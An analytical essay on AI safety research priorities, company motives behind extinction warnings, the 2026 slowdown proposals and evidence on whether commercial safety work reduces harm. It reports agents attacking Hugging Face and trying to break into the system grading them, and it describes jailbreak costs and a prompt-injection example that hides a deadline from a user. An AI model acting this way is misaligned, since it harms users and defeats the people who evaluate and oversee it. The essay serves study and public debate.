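| Finance | Finance, financial | 36 | 9 | 10.1 | 5.9 |
| Accuracy | Hallucination, factual error | 28 | 24 | 7.8 | 15.7 |
| Behaviour | Sycophancy, addictive, persuasion | 16 | 6 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Commerce | Advertising, hiring | 16 | 5 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
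| Disclosure | Model cards, audits | 15 | 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Copyright | Copyright law, data attribution | 3 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

Accuracy is the only sizeable subject to which companies devoted a larger share of their papers than universities did, about twice as large. A model that invents facts can get its maker sued, but it also annoys paying customers, so this result supports the second premise at least as well as the third. Copyright is the clearest test of whether liability influences what companies study. Strauss and colleagues mention nearly 30 copyright lawsuits against AI developers, yet companies account for only two of the papers on the subject.

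This contradicts the idea that published company research had moved strongly towards liability by early 2025. The table combines more than five years, so it does not show whether the share was rising or falling. The data also end before the Raine family sued OpenAI and before most other cases about harm to users.

The keyword search misses some relevant papers and counts some irrelevant ones. The behaviour keywords cover flattery and persuasion but not suicide or self-harm, so a paper on how chatbots respond to suicidal users could go uncounted. They also include "reward hacking", so a paper about a cleaning robot that blinds itself would count as research on a high-risk use. Only 18% of the papers that matched the finance keywords were about safety or reliability, and many of the others may only have tested a model on financial text. The true shares of research on these risks could be lower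 than 4% and 6%.

A larger problem is that companies may do this work in private. The count rules out a large public shift towards liability, but a private shift would also satisfy the third premise.

Universities have less to fear from these lawsuits, yet only 6% of their papers touched the same subjects. If companies neglect these risks purely to protect themselves, universities should have published much more about them, unless something else was stopping them.

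### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Strauss and colleagues find that companies' safety research concentrates on alignment and on testing models before release. They trace both priorities to existential-risk philosophy, which they say treats the model itself as the source of danger and pays less attention to how people use it. Silva counts only topics that are explicitly about catastrophe, and finds that the field's papers almost never address the fears used to make the public case for the field.

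Suppose a company publishes a paper on using people's ratings to train a chatbot to refuse requests for help with explosives. Strauss and colleagues would classify it as alignment, which they would regard as a legacy of worries about extinction. Silva's table would list it as alignment training, outside the four topics tied to catastrophe. The same paper would therefore count as evidence for Strauss and colleagues that existential risk dominates company research, and for Silva that it is nearly absent.

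A paper's title and abstract rarely show whether the researchers saw it as practice for controlling a superintelligence, as many of OpenAI's alignment researchers did, or wanted fewer embarrassing headlines. The vocabulary is also a poor guide. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) finds that "alignment" became a technical focus in OpenAI's publications later than "safety" and "risk" did. By then the word was already acquiring a looser meaning.

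Studies also disagree about what counts as safety research. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used a broad definition that includes making models robust and explaining their decisions. Silva checked how 1,882 papers that they had labeled safety were classified under the narrower definition. Only 27% were classified as safety, while 31% were reliability, 32% were general machine learning and 10% were ethics. The two studies agreed far more on ethics, where 81% of the papers Roytburg and Miller had labeled ethics kept that label.

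Two serious attempts to count safety research at overlapping conferences used different definitions, and about a quarter of the papers that met one definition also met the other. Comparing an early count under one definition with a later count under another could therefore make the field appear to have changed dramatically when it had not.

A method can also stop counting as safety research because it succeeded, as happened with RLHF. A paper that uses RLHF only to make a model better at mathematics has no safety focus, so Silva's definitions would place it under general machine learning. The count of safety papers therefore leaves out the most commercial work that grew out of alignment research. A critic could say that commercial incentives had completely redirected a safety method, while a defender could say that safety researchers had finished a tool, handed it to ordinary engineers and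 moved on.

### Little research on AI in use

The studies agree much more closely that there is very little deployment-stage research, which examines how AI systems behave and affect people once they are in use. In Silva's data, only 0.8% of safety papers, or about 17, used evidence from deployed systems, and 0.4% audited one. Ethics researchers did this more often, but still in less than 5% of their papers.

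Strauss and colleagues found the same scarcity in company research. They used two language models to estimate what share of papers on testing and evaluation dealt seriously with systems in use, and the estimates ranged from about 15% to 35%. Only four papers in their collection covered the moderation and filtering that companies rely on to limit what their products do. None covered addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots.

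Later conference papers did little to close the gap. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched about 18,000 papers from leading conferences in 2025 and found more than 2,000 about safety. Ten dealt with harm to people's thinking or mental health. Two of those were about addiction, and none was about people losing skills because they rely on AI.

Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five causes: regulation, commercial incentives, the difficulty of identifying such harms, researchers' preference for easy progress, and industry's influence on universities. They admit that the list rests heavily on their own perception. Legal pressure explains only part of the pattern. It could account for the many papers on discrimination and hate speech, which laws often cover. But families were suing over chatbots and suicide by late 2024, which should also have led to a rush of papers on mental health.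 Researchers may not have had time to respond, since they probably finished many of the 2025 papers within a few months of the first suit.

Silva provides another rough test of whether worries about users and lawsuits have taken over safety research. If they had, more abstracts should mention harm to people. About 11% did, with little change between 2020–22 (10.6%) and 2023–25 (11.3%). This evidence is weaker than it appears because the count excluded general references to "harmful content", and critics consider work on stopping chatbots from producing such content to be product safety.

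Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them about studies that collect data directly from people. In every discipline they compared, researchers valued such studies more than they practised them. Shortages of time and money may explain much of this gap without any interference from companies. On a scale from 0 to 4, lack of time was the biggest obstacle at 2.6, followed by lack of funding at 2.3, while worry about careers scored only 0.9.

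One interviewee said computational research cost less than $1,000 a paper. Another had planned a $300,000 study of people working with AI but could not run it after losing a grant. Researchers' preferences were another obstacle to studying people. Technical researchers valued such work less than social scientists did, and one interviewee, who was trying to gain acceptance as a theorist, feared that colleagues would dismiss it as "woman" research.

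About 71% of those surveyed worked in universities, and Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through one conference on safe and ethical AI, so the survey is weak evidence about company staff. It does support the rival explanation, which Wentworth illustrated with his two beginners, that a field fills up with work that produces quick results. It also helps explain why universities published so little on risky uses.

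Companies are still part of the explanation, because sharing their records of how people use AI would make some of this research much cheaper. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies keep these records private partly because they could reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation and lead to lawsuits. If so, the risk of lawsuits has shaped the research agenda mainly by keeping outsiders from studying a subject, and companies' control of data matters more here than their grants.

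### Separate communities

Collaboration between researchers might also show whether companies have redirected safety research towards protecting products. AI ethics researchers have long studied bias and offensive outputs, so if companies had moved many safety researchers onto these subjects, the two groups should be writing papers together and discussing each other's arguments.

Roytburg and Miller found little overlap between safety and ethics research in 6,442 papers from the two fields, published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They checked each paper for words from a safety list and an ethics list, and only 609 papers had words from both. Among authors with at least two papers, 83% of collaborations stayed within one field.

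Contact between safety and ethics research looks fragile because it depends on a few authors, but most of that fragility is a general feature of networks in which a few people write a great many papers. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two fields, and the figure was still 53% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random. Their test of distance is more convincing evidence of a divide. Within five steps from one co-author to the next, 16.9% of pairs from opposite fields were connected, against 21.5% with shuffled labels.

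Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score how seriously each of 3,555 safety and ethics papers engaged with the other field, and checked a sample themselves. This gave a similar result to mapping the papers' authors. There was little or no engagement in 95.4% of papers, and most papers never mentioned the other field. Ethics papers were about four times as likely as safety papers to attack the other side's way of thinking, for example by arguing that fear of future extinction hides the harm that AI does now.

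The separation is evidence that safety research did not simply merge into AI ethics. It is consistent with safety researchers taking up product problems and ignoring the people who had studied those problems for years. Both sets of figures combine several years, so they do not show whether the fields were moving closer together.

### What the counts leave out

A count of papers gives a student's summer project the same weight as a year's work by a company team. It also misses research that companies do not publish, which may be a growing share. Strauss and colleagues found that several institutions published fewer generative AI papers in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep fall at Google DeepMind. Competition could explain this, as could the laboratory's added responsibility for developing Google's Gemini products. The unpublished work might be mostly commercial, or it might include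 research on misalignment that the company considered too sensitive to share. Delaney and colleagues' earlier review of 80 company papers also missed unpublished research.

The counts cannot identify causes either. Silva recorded what each paper was about, but not who employed its authors or paid for the work. Strauss and colleagues separated companies from universities, but many university researchers take company money, use company models or hope for a company job. Working at a university is therefore a poor indicator that a researcher is free of commercial influence.

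None of these studies covers conference papers from 2026. Silva collected some but excluded them because several conferences had not yet published their proceedings. The data therefore end before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, before Europe began to enforce its rules on the most capable models, and before most of the lawsuits against OpenAI, so they cannot show whether those events changed what researchers study.

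The most useful missing evidence is about individual careers. Roytburg and Miller have the names of 20,690 authors, but they mapped who wrote with whom and did not follow anyone from one topic to another. Conference papers alone would not be enough to do that, since only six on agent foundations appeared in 2020. A researcher would also need preprints, blog posts and the websites of defunct organisations.

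## The opposite claim, that talk of extinction serves the companies

Some critics of the AI industry reject the claim of redirection and argue that the fear of extinction is good for business, so companies have no reason to play it down. They say the fear makes AI sound enormously powerful, distracts people from the harm AI already does, and encourages rules that only large companies can meet.

Kayser-Bril (2026) makes this argument in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making. The article starts by comparing AI companies with tobacco companies, whose executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and agreed to respond to evidence about smoking by calling for more research. Other industries copied them. Even the nuclear industry, which has real catastrophes to fear,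 always played down its risks. AI executives instead announce that their products could one day wipe out civilisation.

Companies usually hide the dangers of their products because customers, regulators and juries punish them for those dangers. If AI companies advertise theirs, either they gain something from doing so that cigarette makers could not, or their executives believe what they say, or both.

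### Danger as advertising

The ability that makes an AI model dangerous often makes it valuable too, whereas a cigarette doesn't sell for more because it is deadlier. A model that can break into a company's network, for example, can also find the security flaws that the company needs to fix. Investors who hear that a system might outwit humanity can infer that it could also do a great deal of paid work.

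In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published a 38-page essay on the dangers of AI. Quartz counted 12 uses of his phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which describes millions of AI systems smarter than Nobel laureates, and said the essay also read as "a positioning statement". The phrase could equally be used to advertise AI. Mowshowitz (2026), who wants Amodei to be more worried, complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei feels obliged to open his essays with stories about AI's great potential.

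This shows that a warning could work as advertising, but none of these critics measures whether it does. A company can also advertise its product's power by promising cures for diseases, without mentioning danger. Investors already learn from that promise how capable the product is, so a warning adds little except a reason for customers to hesitate.

### Whether future dangers crowd out present ones

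Kayser-Bril's evidence of distraction comes mainly from 2023. That March, Elon Musk and other executives joined a call for a moratorium on new language models, and none of them kept to it. The European Union was then negotiating its AI Act, and politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and information pollution. Kayser-Bril argues that warnings about the end of civilisation made these problems look small and implied that only the makers of AI could control it.

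US government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 did not list societal collapse among AI's risks. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of another open letter on extinction, which the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed that May. Moments later she praised American companies' voluntary rules. According to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act a few months after that.

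The sequence doesn't show why the executives spoke. Kayser-Bril's only evidence about motive is a precedent, the claim that Musk promoted his "hyperloop" transport scheme in 2013 to block a high-speed railway in California. Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it than that they conspired.

The resulting AI Act only partly fits this claim. Fear of catastrophe led to new duties for companies, which counts against the claim. But those duties are already in force, while the EU has postponed its rules for hiring software, as critics would expect if talk of extinction distracts from more immediate harms.

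Elsewhere, talk of extinction has mostly failed to distract from AI's present harms, if anyone intended it to. By Silva's count, the number of ethics papers kept pace with the growth of AI conferences, and most of the lawsuits against OpenAI concern harm to its present users.

### Rules that competitors cannot meet

Regulation can protect large companies because some of its costs are the same for companies of every size. Suppose a law requires safety tests that cost $20 million a year. A developer with annual revenue of $68 billion, roughly Anthropic's rate in the third quarter of 2026, would spend 0.03% of it on the tests. A start-up with revenue of $50 million would spend 40% and would probably give up.

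The revenue thresholds in California's and New York's laws would spare the start-up most of this burden. The companies might still want stricter rules without this exemption, but these two laws are poor evidence that fear of catastrophe keeps small competitors out.

The argument works better for open-weight models, which anyone with enough computing power can download and run. Even a rich developer cannot monitor users or cut off criminals once it gives its model away, but it can do both if it keeps the model on its own computers. A law that required this kind of monitoring would therefore favour companies with closed models, such as Anthropic.

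Those companies had a growing reason to want such a law. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) describes how the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot compete with OpenAI and Anthropic at lower prices. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), a feature for Tom's Hardware, observes that the big American laboratories were warning of risk just as these cheaper models eroded their commercial advantage. The feature draws on expert interviews about whether legislation might be "a convenient way to control the AI market".

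AI companies disagreed in July 2026 over open-weight models, which the Trump administration had considered restricting. Nvidia organised an open letter defending the models. Masnick (2026), on the technology site Techdirt, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not sign at first. OpenAI and Google added their names within days, but Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, did not. Anthropic said it opposed a ban, and Masnick replied that it wanted to ban everything that makes such models good.

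Anthropic's position suited Anthropic's business, and Nvidia's position suited Nvidia's, since people who run open models need chips. Webster also mentions a safety reason to worry about open-weight models, which is that people can use them for cyberattacks and the developer cannot take a model back. A rule can both reduce a real danger and hurt a competitor, so the fact that a company would profit from a rule is only a reason to check the argument for it.

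### What the companies write about safety

If extinction talk is a commercial strategy, it should show up in what companies publish. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* covers 424 web articles and 30 research publications from OpenAI, dated December 2015 to July 2025. The researchers counted how often certain groups of words appeared in the web articles each year.

| Word group | 2017 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to July |
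|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safety, safely | 16 | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| Risk | 0 | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| Policy | 143 | 27 | 20 | 92 | 122 | 57 |
| Alignment | 0 | 5 | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
| Ethics | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

In 2024 OpenAI used "safe" and related words 687 times and "ethics" and its variants seven times. Even that count overstates its interest in ethics, because the article that used the word most announced a new compliance chief whose previous title at Uber was "Chief Ethics and Compliance Officer".

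OpenAI clearly preferred the vocabulary of safety to that of ethics. The researchers conclude that it absorbed ethics into safety, which gave technical staff more authority and left less room for questions of justice. They also call this ethics-washing, but a word count cannot establish that because it doesn't measure what OpenAI did. The count also depends on word choice, so an article about racial bias in a chatbot would add nothing to the "ethics" row if the writer called the problem "unfair" or "unsafe".

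The word counts can mislead. In 2017, OpenAI mostly used "policy" in its reinforcement learning sense, meaning the rule by which a system chooses its actions, so the later drop in the "policy" row does not reflect a loss of interest in government. Some of the 2019 peak in "safety" came from Safety Gym, a research software package. The figures are also raw totals, so they rise whenever OpenAI publishes more text.

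None of the nine word groups in the researchers' main table covers "extinction" or "existential", which is the most serious gap for the argument about extinction. "Safety" might refer to a superintelligence, a teenager's conversation with a chatbot or a customer's data. The surge after 2022 is equally consistent with a company talking constantly about human extinction or about its product.

De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, closely read 75 documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to find out whom the companies made responsible for safety. They took the top 25 search results from each company's website for seven words, such as "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and labelled passages by subject and style of argument.

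They found that the companies spread responsibility widely. The companies said that governments should write sensible rules, and that users should follow the terms of use and not trust a model more than it deserves. Google wrote that companies and developers were ultimately "at the frontline of defense from bad actors", which resembles the message Kayser-Bril describes, that only the makers can control AI. The documents were much vaguer about who should answer for harm after it happened.

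Anthropic wanted regulation to be "as surgical as possible". Google recommended caution about new liability rules and said any change should follow "thorough research establishing the failure" of existing law. Google's position resembles the cigarette companies' request for more evidence, so Kayser-Bril overstates the contrast with tobacco. A company can warn about bioweapons in one document and, in another, ask for more research before liability law is changed.

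The study gives less support to the idea that companies talk about extinction instead of present harm. De and colleagues found catastrophic and existential threats mentioned in the same documents as bias, misinformation and toxic language. Their method also has limits. "Responsibility" was one of the search words, so they were bound to find a lot about it. One researcher labelled all the documents after agreeing the categories with a colleague. They also did not compare the companies with another industry, which might be just as vague about blame.

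### Fears with no product behind them

AI executives did not make up the danger of extinction to sell chatbots, since people such as Yudkowsky feared it long before OpenAI existed. But they may have put that existing fear to use, as Kayser-Bril argues.

Many people who share the fear of extinction have nothing to gain from the companies' success. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 and has warned about AI ever since. He and Yoshua Bengio signed the May 2023 letter. Some of the people most afraid of extinction, such as the essayist who tells engineers never to work for a frontier developer, want the companies shut down, so their warnings are hard to explain as marketing.

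Companies can still profit from warnings by people who dislike those companies. The economist Bruce Yandle called this kind of alliance "bootleggers and Baptists", because preachers and illegal sellers of alcohol both benefited from bans on legal sales. The preachers' sincerity is not evidence of the bootleggers' motives. The commercial value of a belief also has no bearing on whether it is true, so someone who wants to know whether AI could cause extinction has to examine the arguments.

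Warnings also create risks for the companies that issue them. They give legislators a reason to act, and most of the proposals before the US Congress in December 2026 would let a regulator block a company's products. A plaintiff could quote an executive's warning to show that the company foresaw a danger. Politicians sometimes object to the warnings too. In *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*, Stan (2026) reports that a Republican senator attacked Amodei's "alarmist approach" in October, when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

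None of this proves that the warnings lose money overall. But Kayser-Bril counts only the benefits of extinction talk, and a critic should also subtract the costs.

### The slowdown statements of 2026

Talk of extinction had become less fashionable by the start of 2026. Amodei wrote in his January essay that "doomerism" had peaked in 2023 and 2024 and given way to talk of opportunity, although the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than before, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Such worries returned to the centre of company statements that autumn as revenue grew, although we would expect them to have faded further if commercial success pushes them aside.

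*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly. Amodei's reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and tried to break into the system that was grading them. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

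Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others followed. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones.

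Two competitors backed Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call to slow AI development the same day (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "we need to pace the frontier" (Gupta, 2026, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call*). Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI developer, posted "Dario is right" and repeated his view that AGI is a greater risk to humanity than nuclear weapons (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). Gibson also reports that OpenAI had just delayed its Astra model to strengthen the safeguards.

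OpenAI then made its own proposal. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported on 23 November that Jakub Pachocki wanted companies to agree on limits and measure them by perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that on average gives the right next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of ten.

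A week later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before each increase in capability. Altman and Brockman want limits even on perfectly aligned AI because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", as quoted by Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*.

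Amodei's example of a swarm taking over the internet is a catastrophic risk, from which people would recover. Altman and Brockman were writing about humanity permanently losing control of its future, which is an existential risk even if nobody dies. So OpenAI, the company that critics most often accuse of abandoning the field's original worry, now expresses that worry in its official statements.

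### Whether self-interest explains the statements

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that every one of his proposals benefits Anthropic. Karpf writes that the company was already ahead of OpenAI and preparing to sell shares, and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf doubts that embedded evaluators would restrain anyone. The law places examiners inside banks, whereas Anthropic invited its own evaluators. Karpf also argues that an evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the employees at the next desk will eventually apply for a job at the company.

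The point about pay is good, and it applies to any outside group that works closely with rich companies. The point about the share sale is weaker, because Amodei complained that all the companies were moving too fast, and postponing the sale would have cost Anthropic money without slowing its competitors.

Timing does not settle the question either, because both explanations predict a warning in September. The call came as cheap Chinese models were spreading and less than three weeks after METR published its investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

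The content of the proposals is more informative, because an agreement among companies in democratic countries alone would hurt the business that critics accuse Amodei of protecting. Suppose American developers are nine months ahead of the best open-weight Chinese models, and only the Americans slow down, to half their present speed. After a year they would have made six months' progress and their Chinese competitors 12, which would cut the lead to three months. Many customers would then stop paying extra for the American models.

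A global agreement would protect the leading companies' position, and Amodei says openly that coordination should buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". It could also save these companies money, since by slowing down together they could spend less on racing each other. Competition law normally discourages such agreements between rivals, which is presumably why Amodei writes that some kinds of coordination would need government support. Someone seeking only commercial advantage and someone sincerely worried about extinction would both prefer a global agreement, but only the second has much reason to propose the democratic version as an earlier step.

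Other companies rejected the idea altogether. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive told a conference in San Francisco, "Run as fast as you can." ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown. If warnings of catastrophe were simply good for AI companies, Nvidia and Meta would have an incentive to issue them.

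A defender of the commercial theory can answer that each man's view fits his own business. Nvidia sells more chips in a race, the leader wants to keep its lead, and Musk would like time to catch up. But a theory that can explain both support and opposition after the fact predicts neither. It can be tested only if someone says in advance what a self-interested company would refuse to do.

By December, the companies had given up little for the slowdown. OpenAI had postponed a launch, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had allowed evaluators access. Altman acknowledged that monitoring and similar measures "have significant costs" but said they were worth it, ABC News reports. He also said that progress would remain rapid.

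### Extinction in speeches, products in budgets

Both claims could be true, because the claim of redirection is mainly about what companies pay researchers to do, while the opposite claim is mainly about what executives say in public. A company might talk about extinction to attract idealistic recruits and impress governments, then put most of those recruits to work on chatbots. OpenAI's Superalignment team looks like an example. OpenAI announced the team less than two months after Altman signed the letter on extinction, and the team's leader later complained of too little computing power.

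One team's example doesn't establish a pattern, and Anthropic's alignment researchers still work on deceptive models. If the combined theory is right, spending on research into loss of control should stay flat when executives talk about it more. Outsiders could check this if companies published the figures. If the September statements were sincere and had any effect inside the companies, the share of staff and computing power devoted to that research should have risen by the middle of 2027.

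Internal documents would be better evidence of motive, and the states' lawsuits over OpenAI's safety claims could force it to hand over its emails. Those emails would probably show whether executives discussed extinction mainly as a way to win customers or hinder competitors, or were as frightened in private as in public.

The clearest test would be a decision that costs a company money and gives it no advantage over its competitors. OpenAI could face such a decision the first time it finishes a model that exceeds its proposed limit while another developer is already selling one just as capable.

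## Does commercial safety work reduce real harm?

Much of the safety work that AI companies pay for concerns products already on sale. The fifth premise of the redirection claim is that a shift towards such work leaves serious risks neglected. This premise is much weaker if the work prevents serious harm now, or if it produces methods that will also work on more dangerous systems.

### The defence of commercial work

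More than a billion people use AI, and the companies that supply it can see how people use it and change how it behaves. If a university researcher publishes a paper showing that a chatbot mishandles talk of suicide, the developer can fix the problem for every user. Developers have reason to, because customers abandon products that fail them and injured people sue. Methods developed for today's products may also help with worse failures. A company that learns to notice when an AI agent exceeds its instructions on a customer's computer will need the same skill once agents can do far more damage.

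Each step of this argument can fail. Punishment often comes after the harm. Early in 2026, xAI restricted the image generator in its Grok chatbot only after people had used it to make sexualised pictures of real people, including children, and California's attorney general had begun an investigation. A method that works on an AI system too weak to hide what it is doing might stop working on a stronger one. A company can also raise its test scores without preventing any harm.

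### Answers to people in crisis

In October 2025, two months after the Raine family sued it, OpenAI announced an update to ChatGPT developed with help from more than 170 doctors and psychologists. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports estimates from real use, clinicians' ratings, and automated scores on sets of more than 1,000 difficult conversations.

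| Subject | Users showing signs in a given week | Fall in poor answers, real use | Fall in poor answers, clinicians' ratings | Automated score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 0.07% | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.15% | 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, the model in the Raine case. The other comparisons are with the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI released that August.

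These are large improvements, but OpenAI decided what counted as a good answer, and clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable. OpenAI also chose test conversations that were likely to go wrong, so a score of 92% does not mean that ChatGPT fails 8% of distressed users. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gives the same warning and reports one slight decline, in answers about extremism.

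A further update in May 2026 dealt with danger that becomes clear only over a long conversation or several separate ones. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), safe answers in long conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50% in internal tests. OpenAI did not give the starting rate, so this could mean a rise from 40% to 60%, which would still leave many unsafe answers, or from 60% to 90%.

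Anthropic's tests show that a model's safety can depend heavily on where people use it. The system card (a safety document published with a model) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports results for long conversations about suicide and self-harm. Without added instructions, the model responded appropriately in 60% of them, compared with 94% with the standing instructions Anthropic uses on its own website. A company can therefore protect its own users quickly, without retraining the model, but people who use the same model through another business may get much less protection. Anthropic encourages businesses that build products on the model to add similar instructions.

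Progress isn't steady either. The bare model's 60% was barely distinguishable from its predecessor's 54%, because each figure had a margin of error of 14 points. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, a system card from June 2026, had already reported some regressions in answers about suicide and self-harm.

### From better answers to fewer deaths

None of these figures measures how many people were harmed. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a week have conversations that include explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is 150,000 of every 100 million. OpenAI doesn't say how many of them used to get a bad answer, but if it was one in ten and the update cut that by 65%, about 9,750 fewer people a week would get one.

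The update saves about one life a week if one bad answer in 10,000 leads to a death that a good answer would have prevented, and about one life every two years if the rate is one in a million. Both rates are guesses, and nothing OpenAI has published shows which is closer to the truth.

A company could find out more by releasing such an update in some regions before others and comparing deaths and hospital admissions. Delaying the update for some regions would raise an ethical problem if the company already believed the new version was safer, and suicides are rare enough that the comparison might need a very large number of users. Outside researchers could study past updates in a similar way, but they would need usage records that companies keep private. It is reasonable to believe that better answers have helped some people, since doctors judged them better and some users really are in crisis,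 but the size of the benefit is unknown.

### Safeguards against weapons misuse

The UK AI Security Institute has independently tested safeguards against biological weapons. Its researchers pose as attackers and look for a "universal jailbreak", a single method that gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert took ten minutes to defeat the earlier system's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to defeat the later one's.

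Two systems are a small sample, and the institute does not name the developers, so the result may not show one company improving its own product. The institute also got past the safeguards of every system it tested. Seven hours would be a minor delay for someone prepared to spend months on a weapon. But the institute expects a novice to need far longer than its experts, and a longer attempt gives a company more chances to notice and close the account.

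The same models are also becoming more useful to would-be attackers. In one UK AI Security Institute study, people without expertise tried to write a laboratory plan for recovering a virus. Those who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan as those who had only the internet. Safeguards can therefore improve while the overall danger grows. But the institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that a model may answer a forbidden question wrongly, or in a way a novice could not use.

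Unlike many of the benchmark scores that Ren and colleagues examined, these gains did not follow automatically from more capable models. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, attributes them to engineering investment and presents data in which general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack. Companies got better safeguards by investing in them, which supports the defence of commercial work, but it also means that safeguards will not improve at a company that does not invest in them.

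For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), the research group FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four companies' models and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimate was $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 across every subject tested, and under $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000.

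Attackers can choose the model with the weakest safeguards, so Anthropic's and OpenAI's spending prevents less harm than one might infer from the $14,000 figure. An attacker whom Claude refuses can switch to Grok if Grok is capable enough to help. FAR.AI says other developers already use defences against every weakness it found. Google and xAI face much the same pressure from customers and courts as their competitors, but it was evidently not enough to make them match the best safeguards. This may be partly because most victims of a weapon are not customers, and no company could pay for the damage a pandemic would do.

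Data on real misuse would be better evidence than staged attacks. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic reviewed recent use of its models and found no evidence that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content. The finding is encouraging, but it comes from the company itself, and a review can miss the attackers who hid their activity best.

### Agents that obey strangers

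AI agents read emails, web pages and files that strangers have written. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in such text, and the agent follows it as if it came from the user. For example, a hidden instruction might make an agent that sorts email mark a message about a contract deadline as read, so that the user misses the deadline.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. An attempt succeeded if the agent took a specific harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, did not reveal that action in its final answer. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the agent's earlier conversation with its user, which real attackers usually cannot, so Dziemian and colleagues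 treat these rates as an upper bound for single attempts, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

Customers care about prompt injection because the hijacked agent is theirs, and companies have made fast progress on it. VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* reports that, without extra safeguards, attacks on browser agents succeeded 50.7% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 31.5% with the later Opus 4.8. With safeguards, the rate for Opus 4.8 was 0.5%. Anthropic reported no successful attacks on its successor, Opus 5, in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

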